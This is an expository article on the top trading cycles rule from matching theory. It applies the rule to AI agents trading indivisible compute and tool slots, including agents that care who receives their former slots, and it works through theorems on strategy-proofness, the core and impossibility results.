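# Top trading cycles for allocating compute and tools among AI agents that care what others receive

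## The housing market and the top trading cycles rule

Top trading cycles (TTC) is a rule for exchanging indivisible things without money. Each participant brings one item and ranks all the items on offer, and the rule uses the rankings to determine who trades with whom. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf presented TTC in the 1974 paper that introduced the theory of such markets, and they credited the rule to the mathematician David Gale. According to Sönmez's *Minimalist Market Design* (2023), Gale suggested it to Scarf at an early talk on the model. Shapley and Scarf used houses as their example, so economists still speak of a "housing market", though the theory covers any goods that people hold and want one at a time.

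For about twenty years the model was purely theoretical. Economists have since adapted it to practical problems, and *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) lists school seat assignment, social housing allocation, kidney exchange and refugee resettlement among the current uses of TTC and a related rule, deferred acceptance.

AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks, often by operating other software) face a similar problem when they need processors and tools that only one of them can use at a time. One agent may hold a time slot that suits another better, and the other may hold something the first wants in return. TTC can find such trades. How well it serves the agents depends partly on whether they care only about their own slots or also about which other agents gain and lose.

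### The model

A housing market has *n* agents and *n* items. Each agent starts with exactly one item, its endowment, and has no use for a second. Each agent also has a strict ranking of all *n* items, including its own, from best to worst with no ties. The ranking doesn't show how strongly an agent prefers one item to another. No money changes hands. An allocation assigns each item to a different agent. There are six possible allocations for three agents and more than three and a half million for ten.

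For AI agents, the item is a slot, which is one indivisible unit of compute or one exclusive right to use a tool. One agent might hold a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation) from midnight to four in the morning. A second might hold the same chip from noon, and a third the only licence for a circuit simulator. The first agent would gladly trade if its data will not arrive until after its slot ends. The endowments can come from a fixed schedule, a quota or last week's usage. The theory takes them as given and covers only how the slots should be reallocated.

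### How the rule works

TTC runs in rounds.

1. Every agent still in the market points to the holder of its favourite slot among those that remain. An agent whose favourite is its own slot points to itself.
2. Wherever the pointing closes into a loop, each agent in the loop takes the slot of the agent it points to.
3. The agents in the loops leave with their new slots. If anyone remains, the next round begins.

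Every round produces at least one loop, so the rule never stalls. Each agent points to an agent and there are finitely many of them, so a walk that starts anywhere and follows the pointers must eventually return to an agent it has already visited. The agents on the walk from the first visit to the return form a loop. Two loops cannot overlap, because each agent points to only one agent. At least one agent therefore leaves in every round, and a market of *n* agents clears in at most *n* rounds.

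In a three-agent example, A, B and C hold slots a, b and c respectively. From best to worst, A ranks the slots b, c, a; B ranks them a, c, b; and C ranks them a, b, c.

In the first round, A points to B, B points to A, and C points to A. A and B form a loop, so they swap and leave. Only C remains in the second round. It points to itself and keeps c, its last choice, although it wanted a.

The table compares this outcome with the five alternatives. "Places" are positions on each agent's own list, so 1 is the agent's favourite. The last column shows whether A and B could do better by ignoring the allocation and swapping their own slots.

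| A, B, C receive | Places for A, B, C | Could A and B do better by swapping? |
|---|---|---|
| b, a, c (TTC) | 1, 1, 3 | No, this is the swap |
| b, c, a | 1, 2, 1 | B gains, A loses nothing |
| c, a, b | 2, 1, 2 | A gains, B loses nothing |
| a, c, b | 3, 2, 2 | Both gain |
| c, b, a | 2, 3, 1 | Both gain |
| a, b, c (no trade) | 3, 3, 3 | Both gain |

### What the rule guarantees

Economists judge such rules by a few properties. The versions below assume that each agent cares only about the slot it receives. When agents also care about what others receive, how far these properties still hold depends on how strongly they care.

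An allocation is *individually rational* if no agent ends up worse off than if it had kept its endowment. Under TTC, an agent's slot leaves the market only when the agent does, so the agent can always point to itself and never has to point to a slot it likes less than its own.

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no other allocation makes some agent better off and none worse off. Agents who leave in the first round get their favourite slots, so they cannot do better. Agents who leave in the second round get their favourites among the remaining slots. One of them could do better only by taking a slot assigned in the first round, which would deprive a first-round agent of its favourite. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

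Pareto efficiency is a fairly weak standard, since more than one outcome can meet it. In the table, the three-way trade that gives b to A, c to B and a to C is also Pareto efficient. A planner who minimized the sum of places would prefer this trade, which totals 4 against 5 for TTC. Moving to it from the TTC outcome takes C from last place to first and moves B down one place. Because C gains and B loses, Pareto efficiency favors neither outcome over the other.

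The idea of the core rules out the three-way trade. The *core* is the set of allocations where no group can make every member better off by trading only its own endowments. The *strong core* also excludes allocations where such a trade would make some members better off and none worse off. The first three rows of the table are all in the core, but only the TTC outcome is in the strong core. Under the other two allocations, A and B could swap with each other, making one of them better off and leaving the other no worse off.

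Roth and Postlewaite (1977), in *Weak versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, proved that with strict rankings the strong core always contains exactly one allocation, and TTC finds it. Any other allocation must differ from TTC's in at least one loop. The agents in the first loop that differs, together with those in all earlier loops, can trade among themselves and get their TTC slots. None of them loses by this and at least one gains, so the other allocation is not in the strong core.

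It remains to show that no group can improve on the TTC allocation by trading its own slots, making some members better off and none worse off. In any such attempt, the member who left earliest under TTC could do better only with a slot that left in an earlier round, and the holder of that slot is not in the group. That member must therefore receive the same slot as under TTC, so the slot's original holder must also be in the group. The same argument applies to each agent around the loop, so the whole loop belongs to the group and makes the same trades as under TTC. Repeating the argument for the remaining members shows that none of them gains either.

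The distinction between the two kinds of core matters in practice because agents that carry out an allocation that is only in the ordinary core may immediately want to trade again. Roth and Postlewaite illustrate this with an example from Shapley and Scarf in which a three-way trade would give each of three traders its favourite good, but only traders 1 and 2 swap. Trader 2 gets its favourite and has no reason to join another deal, which is enough to keep the swap in the ordinary core. After the swap, though, traders 1 and 3 can both gain by exchanging what they now hold. In a computing cluster, that would mean a second reassignment straight after the first.

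A market with prices would also reach the TTC allocation. If slots that leave in the same round have the same price, and slots that leave in earlier rounds have higher prices, each agent gets its favourite among the slots it could afford by selling its own. In the example, a and b might cost 2 and c might cost 1. Nobody pays anything, but the prices explain why C does badly. A and B each have the slot the other wants most, and C's slot is nobody's first choice. If A came to rank c first, A and C would swap and B would keep its own slot. Biró, Klijn and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets*, proved more generally that an agent does at least as well as before when its item becomes more attractive to others.

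### Why honesty pays

So far we have assumed that agents report their true rankings. But the rule can use only the reported rankings, so an agent might try to do better by submitting a false one. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no agent can ever do better by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. Roth (1982) proved in *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods* that TTC is strategy-proof.

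The proof relies on the fact that an agent's report changes only where that agent points, so the loops that form while it waits are the same whether it lies or not. The agent also loses nothing by waiting. Suppose a chain of agents leads to agent *i*, each pointing to the next and the last one pointing to *i*. That chain stays in place as long as *i* remains in the market, because the favourite slot of every agent in it is still available. So if *i* could have obtained a slot early by pretending to like it best, *i* can still obtain it when its turn comes under an honest report, and can take it then if nothing better is available.

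Even an agent that does badly, such as C, cannot gain by misreporting its preferences. A and B point to each other whatever list C submits, so C always ends up with c. An agent in a TTC market therefore does not need to predict the other agents' reports, which is useful where agents might otherwise spend effort outguessing each other.

TTC is also *group strategy-proof*, which means that no group can coordinate its reports so that some members gain and none loses. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (Klaus, 2026) credits Bird with the first proof of this, in 1984. With strict rankings, a rule is group strategy-proof exactly when it is strategy-proof and *non-bossy*, meaning that no agent can change what others receive without changing what it receives itself. Non-bossiness is more useful when an agent wants to help or harm another than when agents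 care only about their own slots, because it prevents the agent from doing so while keeping the same slot.

### Why no other rule will do

*Strategy-proofness and the strict core in a market with indivisibilities* (Ma, 1994) proved that, with strict rankings, TTC is the only rule that is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof.

The three-agent example shows why. Suppose a rule has the three properties and C's report is fixed. A reports b first and its own slot second, while B reports a first and its own slot second. Individual rationality then allows each of them only a or b, so they either swap or keep their own slots, and efficiency requires the swap.

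If B now returns to its true list, a, c, b, it must still get a, since otherwise it could gain by reporting the false list again. A, which still reports b first and a second, must then get b. If A also returns to its true list, it must still get b by the same argument. Making the two changes in the opposite order shows that B must still get a. So when everyone reports truthfully, A gets b, B gets a and C keeps c, which is the TTC allocation. If an individually rational and efficient rule chose the three-way trade here instead, an agent could gain by lying at one of these steps.

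Later work has strengthened the result. Klaus (2024), in *Characterizing the top trading cycles rule for housing markets with lexicographic preferences*, reports a theorem by Ekici that replaces Pareto efficiency with the much weaker condition that no two agents can both gain by swapping the slots they received. TTC is still the only rule that meets all the conditions.

The argument requires strict rankings, though. It relies on reports that put a desired slot first and the agent's own slot second, and such reports may not exist when slots come in identical copies, as hours on interchangeable GPUs do. Klaus's 2026 paper gives a rule for five agents, three of whom own houses of one type and two of another, that is individually rational, Pareto efficient and group strategy-proof but differs from every version of TTC with fixed tie-breaking. TTC is therefore no longer the only candidate in that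 setting, although it remains efficient and resistant to manipulation.

Sönmez proved in 1999 that, across a broad class of allocation problems, a rule can have Ma's three properties only if the strong core never contains more than one allocation. In the vast majority of those problems, the strong core sometimes contains more than one, so no such rule exists. The housing market is an important exception, but even a small change to the model can mean that no rule has all three properties.

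### What it can mean to be displaced

Individual rationality guarantees only that TTC never gives an agent a slot it likes less than the one it started with. "Displaced" therefore cannot mean receiving a worse slot than the original, but it could mean at least three other things in the example. First, B takes A's old slot, and A may care that B has it rather than C. Second, C loses the slot it wanted. Third, C ends up with the slot it ranks last, while A and B get their favourites.

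When separate markets merge, most agents can lose the slot they wanted. *On the Integration of Shapley–Scarf Markets* (Kumar, Manocha and Ortega, 2020) studies such mergers in housing markets. In its running example, seven agents belong to two markets. Before the merger, five of them get their first choice and the other two, one in each market, get their second. After the merger, those two swap houses with each other and get their first choices. The other five lose their trading partners and keep their own houses, which they rank two to six places below what they had before. No agent ends up with a house it likes less than its own.

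This can happen at any scale. If three markets with 60, 30 and 10 agents merge, as many as 97 of the 100 can end up with something worse. Kumar and colleagues stress that this is the worst case and requires very particular preferences. When agents' rankings are random and independent, everyone gains on average, and the agents in the smallest market gain the most, about 16 places each in their rankings. These averages are encouraging for two teams thinking of pooling their GPU slots, but an agent that had a good arrangement before could still end up with something worse.

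In these examples, the losers mind only because of what happens to their own slots. A *displacement concern*, by contrast, is a preference about what other agents receive, including who gets one's own former slot. Klaus and Meo (2023) added a limited form of this to the housing market: each agent cares about the item it receives and about who receives its endowment. Klaus (2024) notes that the model suits temporary exchanges, where items eventually return to their original holders. Much shared computing fits this description. For example, an agent that lends out a machine for a week may well care who runs what on it.

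In the classical model, a swap that benefits both partners is always a Pareto improvement because it affects nobody else, but this can fail when agents care what others receive. In an example from Klaus (2024), agents 1 and 2 could both gain by swapping the houses they have received. Agent 3 would keep the same house either way, but the swap would move agent 3's old house from agent 2 to agent 1. Agent 3 would rather agent 2 had it, so the swap would leave agent 3 worse off.

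How much trouble this causes for TTC depends on how an agent weighs its own slot against such concerns, and the literature distinguishes three main kinds of preference:

- An agent with *own-share-first* preferences ranks allocations by its own slot and uses displacement concerns only to break ties; Hong and Park (2017), in *Core and Top Trading Cycles in a Market with Indivisible Goods and Externalities*, call such preferences "egocentric", and Klaus's term is "demand lexicographic" where the only concern is who gets one's slot.
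- An agent with *recipient-first* preferences ("supply lexicographic") cares first about who gets its former slot and only then about its own new slot.
- An agent with *additive* preferences adds a value for its own slot to a value for who receives its former slot, so either can outweigh the other.

If agent A in the example would rather see its old slot go to C than to B, its choice of trade depends on which kind of preferences it has. With own-share-first preferences, A still prefers the swap with B to the swap with C, because only the swap with B or the three-way trade gives it b. With recipient-first preferences, A would turn B down and trade directly with C, even though it would get only c. With additive preferences, A's choice depends on the values it assigns. If b is worth 10 to A, c is worth 6, and having C in its old slot is worth another 5, then A prefers the swap with C, worth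 11, to the swap with B, worth 10. If having C in its old slot were worth only 3, the swap with C would be worth 9 and A would prefer the swap with B.

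## Theorems for agents who put their own share first

An agent that puts its own share first may care which slots other agents receive, but it will never accept a worse slot because of that. For such agents, TTC keeps nearly all the guarantees it gives selfish ones. Hong and Park proved this for every kind of displacement concern in a 2017 working paper, which was published in 2022 with the results renumbered. Two other papers study the narrower case in which, besides its own share, an agent cares only about who takes over its slot. *The Temporary Exchange Problem* (Aziz and Lee, 2018) showed that TTC is then strategy-proof and Pareto efficient, and that its outcome is in the core. Klaus (2024) showed that no other rule has a comparable set of properties.

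### What the agents have to report

Write *x*(*i*) for the slot that agent *i* receives in allocation *x*. Agent *i* has own-share-first preferences if two conditions hold:

- Agent *i* is never indifferent between two allocations that give it different slots.
- If agent *i* prefers allocation *x* to allocation *y*, and *x*(*i*) differs from *y*(*i*), then it prefers every allocation in which it receives *x*(*i*) to every allocation in which it receives *y*(*i*).

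Together, the conditions give each agent a strict ranking of slots. In the three-agent example, A ranks the slots b, c, a. We write each allocation as the slots of A, B and C, in that order. A must then rank (b, a, c) and (b, c, a) first, followed by (c, a, b) and (c, b, a), and then (a, b, c) and (a, c, b). Within each pair, A may prefer either allocation or neither. This restriction is strong, since only 48 of the 720 ways to rank six allocations without ties are own-share-first.

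TTC needs only the list b, c, a from A. In a ten-agent market, each agent ranks ten slots instead of millions of allocations, and it doesn't have to disclose which agents it favours or resents.

TTC's allocation is Pareto efficient even though the mechanism ignores agents' preferences over what others receive. By the same round-by-round reasoning as in the classical model, any other allocation gives at least one agent a worse slot. Because agents put their own share first, that agent is worse off no matter what the others receive. So no other allocation can address one agent's concern about displacement without giving some agent a worse slot.

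Individual rationality guarantees less when agents care what others receive. Hong and Park define it by slots alone, so TTC still never gives an agent a slot it likes less than its own. But suppose C likes its own slot best and keeps it while A and B swap. If C would rather A and B had not traded, TTC leaves C worse off than if nobody had traded. This cannot happen to agents that care only about which slot they get and who gets their own, because an agent that keeps its slot is as well off as before and one that trades gets a slot it likes better.

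### Lies that change only what others receive

Displacement concerns create a reason to lie that doesn't exist in the classical model. A selfish agent would misreport only to get a better slot, and Roth's theorem shows that misreporting can't get it one. An agent that cares what others receive might also misreport to change their slots while keeping its own.

Some rules that are safe for selfish agents fail in this way. Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, give the example of a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder does best by bidding its true value. But suppose two bidders value the item at 10 and 7, and the one with the lower value wants to help the other if doing so costs it nothing. By bidding 0 instead of 7, it cuts the winner's price from 7 to 0. If it wanted to hurt the winner instead, it could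 bid 9 and raise the price to 9.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that a rule is safe against such secondary goals exactly when it is truthful for selfish agents and non-bossy. If no agent can affect others without changing its own outcome, a secondary goal gives it no reason to lie. If an agent can, some secondary goal will make lying worthwhile. Their model includes payments, but this argument doesn't depend on them. The designer doesn't need to know what the secondary goals are, or whether they are kind or malicious.

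A motivating example is a broker who represents several buyers. The broker must get the best result for each client, but when two bids are equally good for one client, the broker may choose the one that helps another. An AI agent that requests compute for several users could easily be in the same position.

TTC is non-bossy because of how its loops form. Suppose agent *i* receives slot *s* under its honest report and then submits a new list with *s* at the top. From the first round, it now points to the holder of *s*. It may leave earlier, but in the same loop, since nobody else has changed their list. The other agents also form the same loops, because none of them was going to trade with the members of that loop. Moving *s* to the top therefore changes nobody's slot.

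If a false list also gives *i* slot *s*, moving *s* to the top of that list changes nobody's slot either. Once *s* is at the top, the order of the rest makes no difference, because *i* gets its first choice. The honest list and the false one therefore lead to the same allocation.

Hong and Park extend this reasoning to groups. If every member of a group keeps its slot, we can move those slots to the top of the members' lists one at a time, which again shows that the lies changed nothing. If some members' slots change, earlier proofs for selfish agents show that at least one member gets a worse slot, and a member with own-share-first preferences would refuse. So no group can coordinate its reports to benefit some members without harming any, even counting displacement concerns. The theorem doesn't cover deals that reach beyond the market, such as taking a worse slot today in return for a favour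 next week.

An agent can still affect what others receive if it is willing to accept a worse slot itself. In the three-agent example, A could keep B out of slot a by reporting c as its favourite. C already points to A, so A and C would swap. But A would then get c instead of b, which an agent that puts its own share first would never accept.

### What outsiders do when a group breaks away

The core is harder to define when agents have displacement concerns. In the classical model, a group deciding whether to trade on its own can ignore everyone else. If its members care about what outsiders receive, they need to predict how the outsiders will react. Hong and Park consider two possible reactions. In the first, the whole agreement collapses and the outsiders keep their endowments. The *γ-core* is the set of allocations that no group would break away from if it expected this reaction. In the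 second, outsiders whose trading loops contain no member of the group trade as planned, and the same definition gives the *δ-core*.

The choice matters in an example with four agents, W, X, Y and Z. W and X each like the other's slot best, and so do Y and Z. TTC carries out both swaps, so everyone gets their favourite slot. However, W and X would rather Y and Z kept their own slots, so they like best the allocation in which only W and X swap. All four agents prefer the double swap to every remaining allocation.

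The γ-core is then empty. The double swap is not in it because W and X can break away, swap with each other, and leave Y and Z with their endowments. The allocation in which only W and X swap is not in it either, because Y and Z can break away and make their own swap. Every other allocation fails because all four agents prefer the double swap.

W and X gain from breaking away only if Y and Z then do nothing, but Y and Z would swap. Hong and Park therefore disregard a breakaway that leaves its own members' slots unchanged if the outsiders would undo it, and they call the resulting set the *irreversible γ-core*. They prove that the TTC allocation is always in both this set and the δ-core. The δ-core seems the better model of a computing cluster in which a scheduler carries out every loop, because W and X could not cancel Y and Z's swap.

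### Stability as the harder test

Displacement concerns make Pareto efficiency too easy to satisfy. Suppose P, Q and R hold slots p, q and r. P ranks the slots q, r, p; Q ranks them r, p, q; and R ranks them p, r, q. TTC finds a three-way trade that gives every agent its favourite slot.

In another allocation, P and Q swap and R keeps r. P again gets its favourite slot. If P prefers this allocation because Q, rather than R, holds its old slot, then the allocation is Pareto efficient, since any change would make P worse off. But Q holds p and wants r, while R holds r and wants p. Both would gain by swapping, and the swap fails to be a Pareto improvement only because of P's displacement concern.

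Pareto efficiency thus gives P a veto over a trade between two other agents. If an agent has a single favourite allocation, that allocation is Pareto efficient, however bad it is for everyone else.

Hong and Park use *stability* instead. An allocation is stable if no other allocation gives every agent whose slot changes a slot it likes better. The allocation that P favours is not stable because Q and R could both get slots they like better. With own-share-first preferences, every stable allocation is also Pareto efficient, because a change that harmed nobody would have to give a better slot to every agent whose slot changed, and stability rules out such changes. In the classical model, the two properties are equivalent.

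An operator can check stability from the slot rankings alone, without asking about displacement concerns. In practice, stability means that no agents will want to trade again once they have their slots. TTC allocations are always stable. Conversely, every stable allocation is the TTC outcome for some set of endowments, since TTC leaves a stable allocation unchanged if the agents start from it.

Stability favors Q and R over P, which isn't always right. If p is a machine that holds P's confidential data, P may have good reason to object to R receiving p. An operator who agreed would have to bar R from p before the exchange, because TTC does not account for P's objection.

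### Several stable outcomes

With displacement concerns, the core can contain more than one allocation. This happens in the original three-agent example if A would rather its old slot go to C than to B. Beyond their own share, the agents here care at most about who gets their old slot, so the reactions of agents outside a coalition don't matter and the ordinary strong core is enough.

Under TTC, A and B swap, which gives (b, a, c). The three-way trade gives (b, c, a). Before, this trade was outside the strong core because A and B could swap instead. Now A would lose from that swap, because B would replace C in slot a. No other group can improve on the three-way trade either. A and C already have their favourite slots, and B alone can only go back to b, its last choice. Both allocations are therefore in the strong core, and both are stable.

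This cannot happen under a condition that Hong and Park call *aligned interests*. Suppose an agent receives the same slot in two allocations but prefers one of them. The condition requires all the agents whose slots differ between those allocations to agree on which they prefer. Q and R satisfied it in the previous example, because both wanted the trade that P opposed. B and C do not, because both want slot a, and A's preference depends on which of them gets it. If the condition holds in every such case, the TTC allocation is the only one in the irreversible γ-core and the only one in the δ-core.

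Computing clusters will rarely meet this condition. If all agents rank the slots identically, any reallocation that benefits one agent harms another, so the condition permits no displacement concerns. Agents that mostly compete for the same fast processors would be close to this case.

A better reason to choose TTC when several outcomes are stable is that it is the only rule that is individually rational, stable and strategy-proof, as Hong and Park prove (Proposition 3 in the working paper and Proposition 4 in the published version). If an operator picked the three-way trade to please A, which would also please C, then for some set of rankings an agent could gain by moving its own slot up its list to just below the slot TTC would have given it. The argument is essentially Ma's, with stability in place of Pareto efficiency.

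### Klaus's theorem and pair efficiency

Klaus showed that a much weaker condition than stability is enough. An allocation is *pair efficient* if no two agents can swap the slots they received in a way that makes both better off and nobody else worse off. So a swap that would make a third agent worse off doesn't count against pair efficiency, although it would count against stability. With ten agents, there are 45 swaps to check.

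Klaus (2024, Theorem 1) proves that TTC is the only individually rational, pair-efficient and strategy-proof rule for agents that rank allocations first by their own slot and then by who receives their original one. An appendix extends the result to all own-share-first preferences, including those that depend on who receives slots the agent never held.

The proof supposes that two different rules both have the three properties. Among the sets of preferences on which the rules disagree, Klaus takes one with the shortest lists, counting only the slots and recipients that an agent likes at least as well as keeping its own slot. Any agent that gets different slots from the two rules must then prefer exactly one slot to its own, because otherwise it could shorten its list and the rules would still disagree. One rule therefore carries out a loop of trades while the other leaves every agent in that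 loop with its own slot.

Klaus then changes the list of one member so that it would accept any slot in the loop. Under the rule that had left everyone in place, there must now be two members who would both gain by swapping slots. Their swap affects at most one other agent, whose old slot gets a new holder, and Klaus shows that we can assume this agent welcomes the change. The swap therefore harms nobody, and since the rule did not make it, the rule is not pair efficient.

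In the classical model, TTC and the strong core always give the same allocation, so nobody could tell which of the two properties like these single out. The two differ once the strong core can contain several allocations, and Klaus's theorem shows that the properties single out TTC.

This does not contradict Sönmez's 1999 result that such a rule can exist only if the strong core never holds more than one allocation. His theorem assumes a richer range of preferences, as both Klaus and Hong and Park point out. Roughly, an agent must be able to rank its endowment just below any allocation that it likes better. In the example, A could then say that it would trade for b if C took its old slot but not if B did. An agent with own-share-first preferences cannot say this, since it wants b either way. The results hold because no agent can make such a threat. Once some agents may have recipient-first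 preferences, no rule satisfies Klaus's three conditions.

An open problem is how far the range of preferences can be widened before the theorem fails. Narrowing the range can also make it fail, even among selfish agents, if it excludes the reports on which Ma's proof relies. In *TTC Domains*, Goel and Tamura (2025) state a "top-two condition" that identifies the restricted sets of rankings on which TTC is still the only rule with Ma's three properties. According to Klaus (2026), uniqueness fails on every set that violates the condition and involves at most four houses. TTC keeps its properties when the range is narrowed, but an operator who knows that every agent prefers more memory to less may have other acceptable rules to choose from.

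*Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) relaxes strategy-proofness by considering only lies that improve a group's best or worst possible outcome, which are the lies that people could recognize as profitable without fully understanding the rule. For selfish agents with unrestricted strict rankings, TTC is the only individually rational and pair-efficient rule that is immune to these lies. The result depends on considering groups, because every individually rational and pair-efficient rule is already immune to such lies by a single agent.

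### A test for additive preferences

Many AI agents use numerical scores, so it helps to know when an additive preference is also own-share-first. Let *v*(*s*) be the value an agent places on receiving slot *s*, and let *w*(*j*) be the value it places on its own original slot going to agent *j*. If the agent keeps its original slot, *w* is zero. Its score for an allocation is *v*(*s*) + *w*(*j*).

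The *gap* is the smallest difference between any two slot values. The *spread* is the difference between the highest and lowest values of *w*, counting the zero for keeping one's own slot. The preference is own-share-first if the spread is smaller than the gap. If the agent values *s* more than *t*, moving from *s* to *t* lowers its slot value by at least the gap, and a better recipient for its original slot can make up at most the spread. The agent therefore always prefers *s* when the spread is smaller.

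A values b at 10 and c at 6, as before. If it values its own slot, a, at 1, the gap is 4, the difference between its values for b and c.

| Value to A of having B, C in slot a | Spread | Own-share-first? | What A would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | 3 | Yes | b with B in its old slot (10) over c with C there (9) |
| 0, 5 | 5 | No | c with C in its old slot (11) over b with B there (10) |
| −6, −6 | 6 | No | Keeping a (1) over c with anyone in its old slot (0) |

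The last row shows why the zero has to be included. A has no preference between B and C, but it dislikes lending its slot to anyone. If it reported b, c, a, it might receive c and regret trading. A can fix this by subtracting the 6, its dislike of giving up its slot, from the value of every other slot. The values become 4 for b, 1 for a and 0 for c, so A should report b, a, c. It then has no displacement concern left and passes the test. An agent can build a uniform dislike of lending into its ranking in this way, so only differences between recipients cause real difficulty.

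*The core for housing markets with limited externalities* (Klaus and Meo, 2023) shows that the additive form can express every own-share-first preference in which the agent strictly ranks the possible holders of its old slot and doesn't care how the other agents share the remaining slots. With *n* agents, the proof spaces the slot values *n* points apart and scores the recipients from 0 to *n* − 1. Recipient scores therefore differ by at most one point less than the gap between slot values, so they never outweigh the agent's preference for a better slot.

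They also give an example of preferences that are not own-share-first. An agent values its own slot at 5 and the other two slots at 6 and 1. Relative to keeping its slot, it gains 1 if the first of the other agents takes it over and loses 2 if the second does, so the spread is 3 while the gap is only 1. The agent will give up its slot for the best one if the first agent replaces it, because its total rises from 5 to 7, but not if the second does, because its total falls to 4. With own-share-first preferences, it would take the best slot in either case.

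The test becomes harder to pass as markets grow. If an agent's values for 100 slots range from 0 to 100, at least two of them must be within about 1 point of each other. The spread must be smaller than that gap, which is at most about one per cent of the difference between the best slot and the worst. Two consecutive hours on the same GPU might be almost equally useful, and then even a trivial displacement concern would fail the test.

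If the condition fails only narrowly, however, an agent can gain little by lying. Suppose an additive agent lies instead of ranking slots honestly by *v*. If it still gets the same slot, it gains nothing, because the rule is non-bossy. If its slot changes, the new one must be worse, so it loses at least the gap and can recover at most the spread. It can therefore gain at most the spread minus the gap. In the second row of the table, that is 5 minus 4, or 1 point, which is what A gains in the original market by pretending to like c best. To learn how much this matters for a group of AI agents, an operator would need to measure how strongly they care about each other's slots and how much they value their own.

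## Theorems for agents who weigh displacement against their own share

An agent whose displacement concerns narrowly fail the gap test has little to gain from lying. Stronger concerns can cost TTC all of its main guarantees at once. To see how, suppose the agents in the original three-agent example attach numbers to their preferences:

- A values b at 3, c at 2 and its own slot at 0, and it loses *p* points if B gets slot a.
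- B values a at 2, c at 1 and its own slot at 0, and it loses *q* points if A gets slot b.
- C values a at 2, b at 1 and its own slot at 0, and it doesn't care who gets slot c.

| A, B, C receive | Payoffs to A, B, C | With *p* = 4 and *q* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| b, a, c (TTC) | 3 − *p*, 2 − *q*, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| b, c, a | 3, 1 − *q*, 2 | 3, −2, 2 |
| c, a, b | 2 − *p*, 2, 1 | −2, 2, 1 |
| c, b, a | 2, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 2 |
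| a, c, b | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| a, b, c (no trade) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If everyone ranks the slots honestly, A and B swap and A gets 3 − *p*. If A pretends to like c best, A and C point to each other and swap instead, and A gets 2. A does better by lying once *p* exceeds 1, the difference between A's values for b and c. Once *p* exceeds 3, A would rather not trade than swap with B.

With *p* = 4 and *q* = 3, the TTC outcome leaves both A and B worse off than if they had kept their own slots. It is also inefficient, because all three agents would do better if A and C swapped. So honesty, individual rationality and efficiency all fail in the same market.

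A's lie happens to help everyone in this case, but it would hurt B if *p* = 2 and *q* = 0. Honest reports would then give payoffs of 1, 2 and 0, and the lie would change them to 2, 0 and 2.

A cannot express its preferences as a list of slots, because slot b is worth 3 to A if C takes slot a but only 3 − *p* if B does. An operator could ask each agent to rank combinations of the slot it receives and the agent that takes its old one. Counting the option of keeping its own slot, each agent would rank 5 combinations in a three-agent market and 82 in a ten-agent one. Some rule might be able to use these longer rankings to restore the guarantees.

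### Why longer reports don't help

Klaus proved that once both own-share-first and recipient-first preferences are possible, no rule for three or more agents is individually rational, pair-efficient and strategy-proof (Theorem 2). Individual rationality here means that no agent ends up with a combination of slot and recipient that it likes less than keeping its own slot.

The proof uses a market in which F, G and H hold slots f, g and h:

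- F puts its own share first and ranks the slots g, h, f.
- G puts its own share first and ranks the slots h, g, f. If it must give up g, it would rather F had it than H.
- H puts the recipient first. It would most like F to have slot h, then G, and it likes keeping h least. Between the other two slots, it prefers f to g.

Only two allocations are both individually rational and pair-efficient. One is a three-way trade that gives g to F, h to G and f to H. The other is a swap between F and H, with G keeping its own slot.

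The remaining four allocations can be ruled out. Two of them give G slot f, which it likes less than its own. If nobody trades, G and H would both gain by swapping. If only G and H swap, F and H would both gain by exchanging the slots they now hold, and G would prefer to have F in slot g instead of H.

F prefers the three-way trade because it gets slot g instead of h. H prefers the swap because slot h goes to F instead of G. If a rule picks the three-way trade, H can claim that it would rather keep h than let G have it. Under that report the three-way trade is no longer individually rational, so the rule must pick the swap, which H prefers.

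Now suppose the rule picks the swap. If F claims it would rather keep f than take h, the rule must pick the three-way trade. Whichever allocation the rule picks, one agent can gain by lying. The same argument covers larger markets, since we can add agents who want only their own slots.

Both lies are false refusals. H would actually accept G as a recipient, and F would accept slot h, but an individually rational rule cannot override a refusal, even an insincere one. Own-share-first preferences prevent this kind of threat.

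Knowing in advance which agents put the recipient first wouldn't help the operator. F's false report is still own-share-first and H's is still recipient-first, so neither agent has to misrepresent the kind of preferences it has. One recipient-first agent among agents who put their own share first is enough to cause the problem.

Klaus points out that the theorem also covers additive preferences, because suitable scores can reproduce both kinds of ranking. For example, H could assign 20 points to F getting slot h, 10 to G getting it and 0 to keeping it, while valuing f, g and h at 2, 1 and 0. An operator who wants truthful reports, efficiency and protection for endowments therefore has to change the problem, for instance by allowing payments.

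*The Temporary Exchange Problem* contains an earlier impossibility result that uses Pareto efficiency instead of pair efficiency. In its example, four agents can make either one four-way trade or two swaps. Whichever a rule chooses, some agent can gain by claiming that it would trade with only one particular partner. In that proof, an agent's view of a recipient can depend on which slot the agent receives. Klaus's theorem shows that the problem remains even when agents judge slots and recipients separately.

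### When every agent puts the recipient first

The impossibility does not apply when every agent in the market is recipient-first. The operator can run TTC with the roles of slots and agents reversed. Each slot points to the agent its holder most wants to receive it, and each agent points to its own slot. When a loop forms, every slot in it goes to the agent it points to.

Suppose A and B each most want C to have their slots, and C most wants A to have slot c. Slot a points to C and slot c points to A, so A and C swap slots. B keeps slot b because C has already left and can't receive it.

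*The Temporary Exchange Problem* shows that this reversed rule is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient and that its outcome is in the core. The results still hold if the agents don't care which slots they receive. The rule might therefore suit owners of machines that hold sensitive data, if they care mainly about who runs code on those machines. These owners would rank agents instead of slots.

Each version of TTC works because one of the two agents involved can decide each transfer. When all agents put their own share first, a transfer matters mainly to the agent receiving the slot, and when they all put the recipient first, it matters mainly to the agent giving the slot up. Neither version can resolve the conflict in the mixed market above, where giving h to G matters a great deal to both agents because G wants h more than any other slot and H would rather F had it.

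### When no allocation is in the core

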